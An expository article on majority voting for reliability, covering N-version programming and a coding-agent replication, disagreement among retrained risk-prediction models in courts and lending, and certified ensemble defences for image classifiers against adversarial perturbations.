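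The critics also cited different results from their own flight-control study at UCLA, in which testing before acceptance removed 82 faults from six programs and only one pair of these was identical. But counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found many coincident failures whose causes lay in unrelated parts of the programs. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own specification had left the choice of method to the programmers.

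Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed and the voter would therefore find no majority and return nothing. They answered that a system that returns nothing when it should act has also failed. The objection hardly matters for the launch decision itself, because versions that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer.

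Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. A NASA team that included Kelly ran the same kind of analysis on 20 other programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence. Later evidence favours the critics on a separate question, whether a stricter process reduces shared faults. Bishop describes a 1993 flight-control experiment, with more careful specification and testing, in which the average trio was 13 times as reliable as a single version. Bishop gives a factor of only 4 for the NASA programs. Such factors are hard to estimate, however, since the average rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30 for the same programs.

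Bishop raises the more technical doubt that the launch problem may exaggerate correlation. Many of its outputs are true if any one of several conditions is true, so an error in one condition is visible only when all the others are false. Let P₀ be the share of inputs on which they are false, and suppose each of two versions gets its condition wrong at a rate e, independently of the other version and of the other conditions. Each version visibly fails at rate eP₀, so independence predicts that both fail at rate (eP₀)². In fact both fail at rate e²P₀, which is 1/P₀ times higher. If P₀ is 5%, failures coincide 20 times as often as predicted, although the underlying errors are independent. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply coincident failures in the launch problem by ten or even a hundred, enough to account for the excess of 1986. Such masking can't be the whole explanation, because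 the NASA programs had little scope for it and still failed together, largely through near-identical mistakes.

### Correct programs that disagree

Three versions can also disagree when none contains a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem, and *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter from a book on fault-tolerant software, explains their argument. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so two correct ways of calculating the same quantity can give slightly different results. If the specification requires comparing the quantity with a threshold, the results may fall on opposite sides of it.

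Suppose a specification says to multiply a first measurement by a second, divide by a third, and act if the result exceeds 90. The second measurement is 97 and the third is 83. Three versions keep four significant digits at every step:

- Version 1 multiplies the first measurement by the second, then divides by the third.
- Version 2 divides the second by the third, then multiplies by the first.
- Version 3 divides the first by the third, then multiplies by the second.

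| First measurement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Vote on acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.99 | 89.98 | 90.00 | 89.98 | 3–0 against |
| 77.00 | 89.99 | 90.01 | 89.99 | 2–1 against |
| 77.01 | 90.00 | 90.02 | 90.00 | 2–1 against |
| 77.02 | 90.01 | 90.04 | 90.02 | 3–0 in favour |

At 77.00, version 2 rounds 97/83 up to 1.169 and ends just above the threshold, while the other two end just below it. Real programs keep many more digits, so the range in which they split is much narrower, but it doesn't disappear. Even the unanimous votes are fragile here, because a rise of 0.03 in the first measurement turns a 3–0 vote against into a 3–0 vote in favour.

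A single comparison does little harm, because two versions still agree and either answer is usually acceptable so close to the threshold. The vote can fail when the programs make a second comparison. At 77.00, versions 1 and 3 both decide not to act and go on to the next step, which might compare another quantity with 40. If version 1 gets 40.01 and version 3 gets 39.99, they also disagree. Version 2 might then set a valve to 60% open, version 1 to 40% and version 3 to 20%. Any one of these settings may be acceptable if its program runs alone, but the voter has three different outputs and no majority.

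Rounding before the comparison only moves the point around which versions disagree. If every version rounds to a whole number first, 90.49 becomes 90 and 90.51 becomes 91, so versions split around 90.5 instead. A tolerance has the same effect. If "exceeds 90" means "exceeds 90 by more than 0.05", the versions split around 90.05. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved that no such rule can work if each version applies it to its own number without communicating. With whole numbers, for example, a rule that always gives neighbouring numbers the same result must treat 1 and 2 alike, then 2 and 3, and so on. It therefore gives every number the same result, which makes the comparison useless.

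The versions could instead agree on a shared value at fixed points before each comparison. The chapter describes this as impractical, along with exact arithmetic and choosing an output at random. Shared checkpoints also require every team to calculate the same intermediate quantities, and Knight and Leveson criticised the UCLA experiments for limiting diversity in this way.

Their own proposal with Brilliant was a confidence signal. Each version checks whether any of its comparisons was too close to trust and, if so, abstains by signaling the voter to ignore its output. This protects the vote from arbitrary splits, but it removes votes where versions are likely to disagree. If versions abstain on any result within 0.05 of the threshold, all three abstain in every row of the table, leaving no votes to count.

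How much this matters depends on what the system stores. A controller that calculates each output from the current readings alone will usually recover as soon as the readings move away from the threshold. If an aircraft's software stores a flight mode that depends on height, two versions may briefly store different modes, but they will agree again after another height measurement. But if one version permanently rejects a sensor as broken while the others keep using it, the versions may never agree again. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* finds no practical remedy for such systems except switching to a backup or a fail-safe mode.

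### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming was expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a written request, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used such agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 language models, and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were then tested on a million random inputs.

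More than half of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The rest failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table compares these results with those from 1986. It also gives the rates expected for trios if failures were independent, calculated from each experiment's failure counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
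| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but their groups of three were worse. Coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number for the agents in 2026 and ten times for the students in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the agents' mistakes were less correlated, because the count treats an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which 18 do.

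All the totals that Ron and colleagues report fit a simple pattern: 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on ten different inputs, and no other failures coincide. In this pattern, a trio fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. Another 46 trios contain the other pair and fail on its ten shared inputs. The remaining 11,844 trios never fail, which matches the number in the paper.

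Most of the gain from voting came from removing failures that only one version had. These made up about 230 of the average version's 387 failures, and voting removed all of them. A single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, caused most of these. The failures that versions shared fell much less, from 157 per version to 131 per trio. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that a vote protects against one unusually bad program, but the threefold improvement would have been much smaller without that program.

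More votes would also help with the shared failures, because the 18 versions that fail are a minority of the 48. On the 419 inputs, a randomly chosen version is wrong 37.5% of the time, a majority vote of three random versions is wrong 31% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 19% of the time. All 48 together would vote 30–18 for the right answer.

Changing the programming language or the agent made little difference. There were 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions had failures, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. The Shape of Code gets slightly different counts for each language but also finds far more coincident failures than would be expected if versions failed independently. It cautions against concluding that agents write more reliable programs than people, since later studies of human programmers also found much lower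 error rates than those of the 1986 students.

An engineer who knew which versions never fail would not need a vote. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, found that when versions differ greatly in reliability, the best one alone beats every voting scheme they tried. They studied 20 programs with failure rates from under 1% to over 60%. In one trio of programs with unequal reliability, a majority gave the right answer on only 209 of 500 inputs, and all three outputs differed on the other 291. Finding the best version takes a lot of testing, however, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

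### Faults and thresholds

The faults behind most of the agents' shared failures involved circles. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has radius 2, but the circle through all three has radius 4.25. The faulty versions therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit at every specified radius from 2 up to 4.25. At radius 3, a trio with two faulty versions would return the wrong answer by a single vote, and moving the third point up or down by 0.1 would not reverse it.

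Two versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed differently. They measured an angle the other way round from the reference program. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification's comparison routine allows for a small error proportional to the numbers it compares, so they can disagree when the angle is almost exactly at the threshold. Ron and colleagues blame an ambiguity in the specification. These two versions are probably the pair with ten shared failures.

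Both kinds of failure had occurred in 1986. Some students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees and forgot that an angle of zero also qualifies. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Cosines barely change near zero, so angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines that both round to 1.0000. This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, always on borderline inputs, but it made two or more of them fail together only eight times. Knight and Leveson classed it as the programmers' mistake, which is fair when the specification determines the right answer. Near a threshold, however, a version can also be counted as failing only because its last digits differ from the reference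 program's.

The votes alone don't show whether a 2–1 split comes from a fault or from a nearby threshold. An engineer can find out by recording how close each comparison was, or by running the versions again with slightly different inputs. Near a threshold, the split usually disappears when the input changes slightly in either direction. A fault like the one with the circles persists over a wide range of inputs, and the program needs to be corrected. If the versions are all correct, the designer has to decide what the system should do when the vote is too close, such as keeping its previous output until the next reading.

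## Retrained models that split over the same defendant or borrower

A controller can keep its previous output until the next reading, but a court or a bank usually has to decide about a person once. Many courts and banks consult a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. The model learned from past cases, and a slightly different set would have produced a slightly different model. Most people would get the same prediction either way, but for some it depends on which records happened to be in the training data.

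### Bagging and predictive multiplicity

An engineer can find the defendants or borrowers that retrained models split over by training the model many times. There is usually only one dataset, so each model is trained on a bootstrap sample of n records, drawn with replacement from the n available. The chance that a given record is left out of a sample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. Of 101 models trained this way, about 64 are trained on the record and 37 are not.

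Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", takes a majority vote among these models. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996. It helps most with training methods that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* favours an explanation by Grandvalet, in which a few unusual records have a large influence on any model trained on them. Each of these records is missing from more than a third of the samples, so it has less influence on the vote. Accuracy usually improves because such records are often outliers, but it can fall if they were the informative ones.

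Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models are each right about 90 of 100 borrowers. If both are wrong about the same ten, they agree about everyone, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree about twenty people. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often two models disagree. A "Rashomon set" is all the models of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. The name comes from the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Bagging has no such accuracy requirement and uses whatever models the samples produce.

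### Measuring agreement across retrained models

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure how much a prediction depends on the training sample. Their measure is the chance that two models, trained by the same procedure on different samples, give one person the same prediction. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, with B models in total, then

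agreement = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For a 51–50 vote among 101 models, this is 1 − 5,100/10,100, or about 0.495. The result is slightly below one half because a model can't be paired with itself. Each of the 50 dissenters, for example, agrees with 49 other models and disagrees with 51.

| Split of 101 models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 51–50 | 0.495 |
| 60–41 | 0.513 |
| 76–25 | 0.624 |
| 87–14 | 0.759 |
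| 96–5 | 0.905 |
| 101–0 | 1 |

These values are easy to mistake for the majority's share of the votes. A three-quarters majority has an agreement of only 0.62, and an agreement of 0.75 requires at least 87 of the 101 votes.

Bagging returns the majority answer even when the vote is 51–50. Cooper and colleagues point out that training two more models could reverse that answer, because both might vote with the minority and make the count 52–51 the other way. If each new model is equally likely to vote either way, the reversal happens one time in four.

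Training far more models would make the majority vote stable, but the individual models would still disagree. Suppose a training procedure flags a certain defendant as likely to reoffend in 51% of runs. An ensemble of 101 models would fail to flag the defendant about 42% of the time, while an ensemble of 100,001 would almost always flag them, even though about 49% of its members would vote the other way. Cooper and colleagues consider such a prediction arbitrary however reliably the ensemble repeats it. They criticise an earlier method by Emily Black and colleagues for abstaining only when there are too few votes to tell which answer most models would give. Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what the vote is for. A court that only wants consistent results could accept the larger ensemble, but a defendant who asks why they were flagged would learn that almost half the models disagreed.

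Agreement among the models doesn't depend on what the person later did, so all 101 can agree and be wrong. Cooper and colleagues see an advantage in not relying on recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination. Some risk tools, for instance, learn from rearrests, and police arrest some groups more often than others.

### COMPAS and other datasets

Cooper and colleagues trained several million models on datasets ranging from 690 people to about 577,000. The best-known dataset, COMPAS, records whether each of 6,167 people reoffended within two years. It is named after a commercial risk tool that the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2016. Other datasets covered income, credit in Germany and Taiwan, and mortgage applications in New York and Texas. The team typically trained 101 models of each type on bootstrap samples and repeated this for ten splits of the data into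 training and test sets.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had an agreement below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had an agreement close to one half. The forests disagreed this much even though each one already combines the votes of many trees. On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000, most people had an agreement above 0.9.

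The team then made the ensemble abstain whenever agreement was below 0.75. The table gives the results on COMPAS, with ranges where the rates for white and non-white people differed. The last column shows the gap between the two groups in false positives, which are people wrongly predicted to reoffend.

| Type of model | People referred | Error of a single model | Error when the ensemble answers | False-positive gap, before and after |
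|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22–23% | 33% | 28–29% | 2.1 to 3.0 points |
| Random forest | 54% | 36–37% | 23–24% | 2.0 to 3.2 points |
| Decision tree | 62–64% | 38–39% | 22–24% | 0.2 to 4.0 points |

Abstaining reduced error for every type of model, partly because of arithmetic. If the models split evenly over a person, one picked at random is wrong half the time, whichever label is correct, so excluding such people is bound to lower the average error of single models. On Old Adult, error was close to 40% among people on whom the ensemble of forests abstained and 8% among the rest.

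Cooper and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that most datasets in fairness research are close to fair once we account for arbitrary predictions. They found that single models trained on the same small dataset can have very different error rates for each group, so a study of a few models may report a gap that a study of a few others would not. This is a good reason to distrust such studies, but the false-positive gap on COMPAS was small to begin with, and abstaining widened it for all three types of model.

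The gap in false positives between non-white and white people was also small partly because of how the tables calculate errors. Their false positives and false negatives add up to the total error, so each is a share of everyone in the group. The usual false positive rate, which the paper defines, is a share of only those who did not reoffend. In the results for single random forests, 18% of non-white people were false positives and 51% did not reoffend, so the usual rate is 18/51, or 35%. The rate for white people is 26%, which makes the gap nine points rather than two. With abstention, the rates fall to about 20% for non-white people and 10% for white people, which helps both groups but leaves the gap almost unchanged.

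A second version of the method refers fewer people. Each of its 101 members is itself a bagged ensemble of 51 models. With random forests on COMPAS, this reduced referrals from 54% to 11%, but error on the remaining cases was 30–32%. Suppose a single model flags a defendant with probability 60%. Two such models agree 52% of the time, so the simple version abstains. If 51 such models vote independently, the majority flags the defendant with probability 93%, and two such majorities agree 87% of the time. The second version therefore gives an answer, though it has no more information about the defendant than the first. By Cooper and colleagues' argument against Black's method, this answer is still arbitrary.

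### A prison tool whose models mostly agree

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built possible replacements from the records of 17,542 releases. Each replacement adds points for features such as age at first offence and level of education, and predicts a return to prison if the total reaches a threshold. Ten searches from different random starting points produced 78 models with similar error rates and similar gaps between groups. For the 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 models made the same prediction in nearly 70% of cases, and two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time.

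Similar accuracy alone would not have guaranteed so much agreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when about the same number of models is wrong about each person. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the study's basic models, average agreement could be as low as 54%. The models agreed much more often than this because they mostly made the same mistakes. They assigned points to the features in very different ways, yet disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

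Part of the contrast with COMPAS comes from the type of model. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, 22–23% of people fell below the 0.75 threshold with logistic regression, and more than 60% did with decision trees. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates that predictions conflict in 44% of COMPAS cases with linear models and 69% with decision trees. The Catalan scoring systems are linear and conflicted over about 30% of cases, so the difference is modest when we compare linear models.

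Cooper and colleagues also changed the training data for every model, while all 78 Catalan models were trained on the same records. Resampling those records might have produced more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements also increased agreement. No adverse feature could lower a person's score, and the models had to have comparably small gaps between groups, which left fewer acceptable models. The COMPAS data also had 404 features for 6,167 people, compared with 43 features for about 10,000 training records in Catalonia, and a model with more features per person can more easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Singh and Castillo caution that their 91% applies only to the models they found. A deliberate search might still find an acceptable model that reverses a prediction on which these 78 agree.

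Instead of abstaining, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so that the tool flags a person only if every model does. They justify this by the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. Of every 1,000 people released in 2019, about 290 returned to prison. One of the study's basic models would wrongly flag about 305 of those who did not return and miss 49 of those who did. Using the lowest score would wrongly flag 197 and miss 90.

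The rule's higher accuracy comes partly from the training data. People who returned to prison made up 55% of the training records but only 29% of the 2019 releases, so a single model flags people too readily, and a rule that flags fewer people corrects for this. The vote also remains fragile under this rule, but at a different point. When all 78 models flag someone, a change in any one model's vote clears that person. Adding models can lower a person's lowest score but cannot raise it, so the number of people flagged depends on how many models the designer keeps.

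These results also show that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence when errors are correlated. The rule flags about 397 people in every 1,000, all by 78 votes to none, and 197 of them did not return to prison. A unanimous prediction of reoffending was therefore wrong about half the time. If nine independent members were each right 70% of the time, their unanimous votes would be wrong about once in 2,000.

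### Combining the margin with local variability

Checking every applicant against 101 models is expensive, so it would be useful to identify unstable predictions with only a few. The score that Banerjee and colleagues proposed in September 2026 can do this. For two answers, it is

score = |average probability − 0.5| − average change in a member's probability,

where the first term is the margin and the second, the local variability, comes from making small random changes to the input. Consider three borrowers:

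| Borrower | Average probability of default | Average change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A lender that refers everyone with a score below 0.10 would refer borrowers 2 and 3. Checking only the margin would miss borrower 2, whose average is far from 0.5. This borrower's predictions change sharply with small differences in the application, so other equally accurate models could easily put the borrower on the other side. Checking only variability would miss borrower 3, whose predictions hardly respond to small changes but whose average is so close to 0.5 that another ensemble's average might fall below it.

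The second term averages the size of each member's change, ignoring direction. If half the members rise by 0.25 and half fall by 0.25, the penalty is 0.25 even though the ensemble's average hasn't moved. This is deliberate, because members that react so differently to a small change are likely to disagree with other models too.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on language models that they had fine-tuned repeatedly with different random seeds. For each task they kept 100 models of similar accuracy and measured how much the models disagreed. Scores from ensembles of one, five or ten models tracked this disagreement better than either the margin or the variability did alone. They set the referral threshold by capping referrals at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, so an ensemble that is wrong 17% of the time could refer up to 32% of cases. On a paraphrase-recognition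 task, a single model failed to refer about 40% of its errors, an ensemble of three about 25%, and an ensemble of all 100 about 15%. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models.

The tests included data on income and on bank customers, but not on defendants or loan decisions. The random changes applied to the models' internal representation of each input, so they don't correspond to simple changes like a slightly higher salary. The score can't detect a mistake that all the models make confidently, which would be a serious weakness in a setting like the Catalan one.

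### Returning both answers

The inflated argmax can return more than one answer when a vote is close. With two answers and a tolerance ε, it returns both whenever their average probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. If ε is 0.1, it returns both when each answer's average probability is between about 0.465 and 0.535. In a vote among 101 models, it would return both answers for splits from 51–50 to 54–47, and only the winner at 55–46 or wider. To switch from returning only one answer to returning only the other, the average probability has to move by at least the width of that range, about 0.071.

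Soloff and colleagues, who introduced the rule in 2024, combined it with subbagging, a version of bagging in which each model learns from a smaller sample drawn without replacement. The combination comes with a guarantee about removing one record from the training data. Suppose each model trains on half of the n records and the ensemble has a very large number of models. For any person, the share of single-record removals that could change the answer from A alone to B alone is at most

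1 / (2ε²(n − 1)).

The bound holds because a member's output can vary only between 0 and 1 from sample to sample, and all n records together account for that variation, so few of them can have a large effect. The squared change in the ensemble's probability, averaged over all n possible removals, is at most 1/(4(n − 1)). With ε at 0.1 and 1,001 records, at most 5% of removals can move the probability by the required 0.071. With 10,001 records, the limit is 0.5%. The guarantee holds for any training method, however unstable, but it doesn't cover collecting a new dataset, and removing one particular record may still change the decision.

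*Evaluating Ensemble Methods* tested these techniques mainly on verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms and medical history, and a classifier assigns a cause of death. Subbagging made unstable classifiers much more stable, but it could make stable ones less so. A simple model trained on all the records may hardly change when one record is removed, whereas training an ensemble on random samples adds noise from the sampling. When 101 models are evenly split on average, the share voting for one answer varies by about five percentage points from one ensemble to the next. Reducing this to half a point would take about 10,000 models. The inflated argmax can reduce this instability.

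The paper also reports that averaging models from the Rashomon set, all trained on the full data, made unstable classifiers more stable only if the models disagreed enough. If two features carry the same information, one model may use the first and another the second, but averaging the models changes nothing because their predictions are identical.

A rule that always returned every possible answer would be perfectly stable, so the size of the returned set also matters. A doctor may find it useful to narrow many possible causes of death to two. But a judge who receives both "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend" learns only that the vote was close, so when the inflated argmax returns both answers to a yes-or-no question, it is effectively abstaining.

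### Who decides the close cases

When an ensemble abstains, someone still has to make the decision. With random forests and a threshold of 0.75, a court using data like COMPAS would have to review 540 of every 1,000 defendants without a prediction. Logistic regression would leave about 230 without one, but would make more errors on the rest.

Referrals can also fall unevenly on different groups. On Old Adult, the ensemble of random forests abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues found such differences rare, and argue that it is better to refer one group more often than to give it more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions. This is reasonable if referral leads to a prompt and careful review. But Meyer and colleagues point out that abstaining often means taking no action, which for a loan applicant amounts to a refusal.

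Banerjee and colleagues assume that the human expert decides every referred case correctly, but Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. A model's original score can also still be used against someone after a reviewer lowers it. Singh and Castillo describe reports from Catalonia in which staff lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then used the original score to oppose release.

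People who might be subject to such decisions nevertheless prefer human review. Meyer and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers about eight tasks and offered six ways to proceed when two equally good models disagree:

- let a human expert decide;
- train a more complex model;
- keep the original model's answer;
- choose at random;
- default to the outcome the person wants;
- default to the outcome the person doesn't want.

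Respondents most often preferred the human expert. They strongly opposed keeping one model's answer, and random choice was the least popular option. Their preferences varied with the stakes and with whether the decision was a reward or a punishment. Learning about the disagreement made them more likely to think the outcomes might be unfair, but no more likely to think using the model was inappropriate.

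Some philosophers defend random choice because institutions that rely on the same model can all refuse the same person. If five lenders use the same ensemble and it votes 51–50 to refuse a borrower, all five refuse. If each lender had independently trained a single model with a 50.5% chance of refusing the borrower, the chance of five refusals would be only about 3%. Choosing at random would protect the borrower in the same way, but each lender would have to defend a lottery. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, and Black and colleagues argue that giving reasons is already difficult when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

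## Image classifiers voting on slightly altered pictures

With image classifiers, the usual worry is that the picture will change, not that the models will be retrained as a bank's are. An attacker can usually compute a change to a correctly labeled photograph that is too slight for people to notice but makes a neural network return a different label. Engineers call this an adversarial perturbation. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, warn that altered medical scans could lead to misdiagnoses and that altered traffic images could cause self-driving cars to take wrong actions.

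Researchers often measure the size of a change by its ℓ2 distance. They scale every pixel value to between 0 and 1, square the change in each value, add the squares and take the square root. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same size of change spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph would alter each by less than one step.

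A failed attack does not prove that a picture is safe, and stronger attacks have defeated many defences that once seemed to work. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a chosen size alters the classifier's answer on a given picture. Most certification methods can fail to certify a picture that is safe. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which the answer is both right and certified.

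### How many pictures a vote can certify

By the distance bound for votes, an ensemble's right answer is safe if more than half of its members have certificates for it. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-member example in which each member has certificates for the right answer on only 50 of 100 pictures, yet the vote is certified on 75. The last column of the table shows an arrangement with the opposite effect, in which each member again has 50 certificates but only 25 pictures have a certified majority.

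| Pictures | Members with certificates, best case | Members with certificates, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 26–50 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 51–75 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 76–100 | none | 3 |

These are the most extreme results possible. The members have 150 certificates between them and a majority takes two, so at most 75 pictures can have a majority. The minimum is 25, which occurs when each of the 100 pictures has one certificate and the other 50 certificates fall in pairs on 25 pictures. The vote would certify 50 pictures if the three members were identical, and an average of 50 if their certificates were independent. For nine members that each certify half the pictures, the limits are 10 and 90.

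In their own experiments, Mangal and colleagues never found a vote with higher certified robust accuracy than its best member. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. Voting raised ordinary accuracy from 54% for the best member to 57%, but lowered certified robust accuracy from 46% to 37%. At least one member had a certificate for the right answer on 52% or more of the photographs, so on at least 15% exactly one member did, which was not enough for a majority. The paper attributes such results to too much overlap between the members, but on those 15% the vote had no certificate because the members overlapped too little.

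There was almost no overlap in another ensemble, which Eric Wong and colleagues built to read handwritten digits. It had six networks, and each after the first trained only on pictures that the earlier ones could not certify. The best network had a certified robust accuracy of 95.5%, but an equally weighted vote among all six had 0.01%. An optimisation method that Mangal and colleagues used to choose the weights gave 99.6% of the weight to the first network.

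### Three lines in the plane

Counting the members' certificates gives only a guaranteed minimum for how much change the vote can withstand, because the majority can survive changes large enough to flip any one member's vote. Suppose a picture consists of two measurements, so we can draw it as a point in the plane, and three classifiers each divide the plane with a straight line. The picture is at the origin, and the lines form an equilateral triangle around it, each one unit away. Each classifier votes A on the side of its line that contains the triangle and B on the other, so the vote at the origin is 3–0 for A.

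Moving the picture 1.1 units straight towards any line crosses it and flips that member, but A still wins 2–1. To flip the ensemble, the picture has to cross two lines, and the nearest place to do that is just past a corner of the triangle, two units from the origin. Some change of 1.1 units can therefore flip each member, but no change smaller than 2 units can flip the majority vote. The distance bound would have guaranteed this only up to 1 unit.

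How much the vote gains depends on the angle between the directions in which the members are easiest to flip. If two members are each one unit from flipping and the angle between those directions is θ, flipping both takes a change of at least

1 / cos(θ/2).

This is 2 at 120°, as in the triangle, and 1.41 at 90°. At 10° it is 1.004, so nearly the same change that flips one member flips both.

Three lines can also separate pictures that one line cannot. For example, three B pictures could lie around the triangle, each four units from the origin and directly beyond a corner. No single line separates the A picture from all three B pictures, because the A picture lies in the middle of them. The vote classifies all four correctly, and still does after any change smaller than one unit. But the vote on each B picture is only 2–1, so moving the picture across either of the two nearest lines flips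 the answer.

Kurtz (2022), in *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming*, uses a similar picture to motivate a training method. The method adds one line at a time. Before adding each line, it moves every training example, within a permitted distance, to a position that tends to fool the existing lines. It then trains the new line on the moved examples, giving more weight to those that most of the lines get wrong. In Kurtz's tests, the ensemble depended less on the choice of permitted distance than a single robust line did, but it was sometimes slightly less accurate.

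### Trusting the first certified member

A cascade combines certified classifiers without a vote. It runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer, or the last member's answer if none is certified. When a member's answer is certified, the cascade reuses that certificate as its own. A cascade seems to certify more pictures than a vote, since one member's certificate is enough. Reusing the certificate is flawed, however, because a small change to the picture can change which member supplies the answer.

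Suppose each picture is a single number and a certificate covers changes of up to 1. Member 1 labels pictures below 0 "cat" and pictures above 0 "dog". Member 2 uses the same rule with a threshold of 2.

| Picture | Member 1 | Member 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | dog, no certificate | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| 1.2 | dog, certified | cat, no certificate | dog, certified |

Both members' certificates are true, since member 2 answers "cat" everywhere within 1 of 0.8 and member 1 answers "dog" everywhere within 1 of 1.2. But moving from 0.8 to 1.2, a change of 0.4, flips the cascade's certified answer. A sound voting rule would certify neither picture, because only one of the two members has a certificate for each picture.

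Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that searches for such switches. One cascade of digit classifiers had certified right answers on 96.3% of test pictures. The attack changed 89% of those answers, leaving the cascade right on only 11% of the test set. Its best member alone had a certified robust accuracy of 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the attack defeated between 3% and 18% of the certified answers. They write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but in their results this was true of only seven of the 15 cascades, and all seven classified digits. Still, one defeated certificate is enough to show that a cascade's certificates do not prove its answers are robust.

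### One classifier voting on noisy copies

An engineer can also hold a vote with a single classifier by running it on many altered copies of the same picture, a method called randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and return the answer with the most votes. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ at 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 photograph has a size of about 190, while the certificates cover changes of around 1.

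Smoothing works because two similar pictures have nearly the same range of noisy copies, so their vote shares can't differ much. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. With two possible answers, the vote keeps its answer under every change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. These are the certified distances when σ is 0.5:

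| Winner's vote probability | Standard deviations | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

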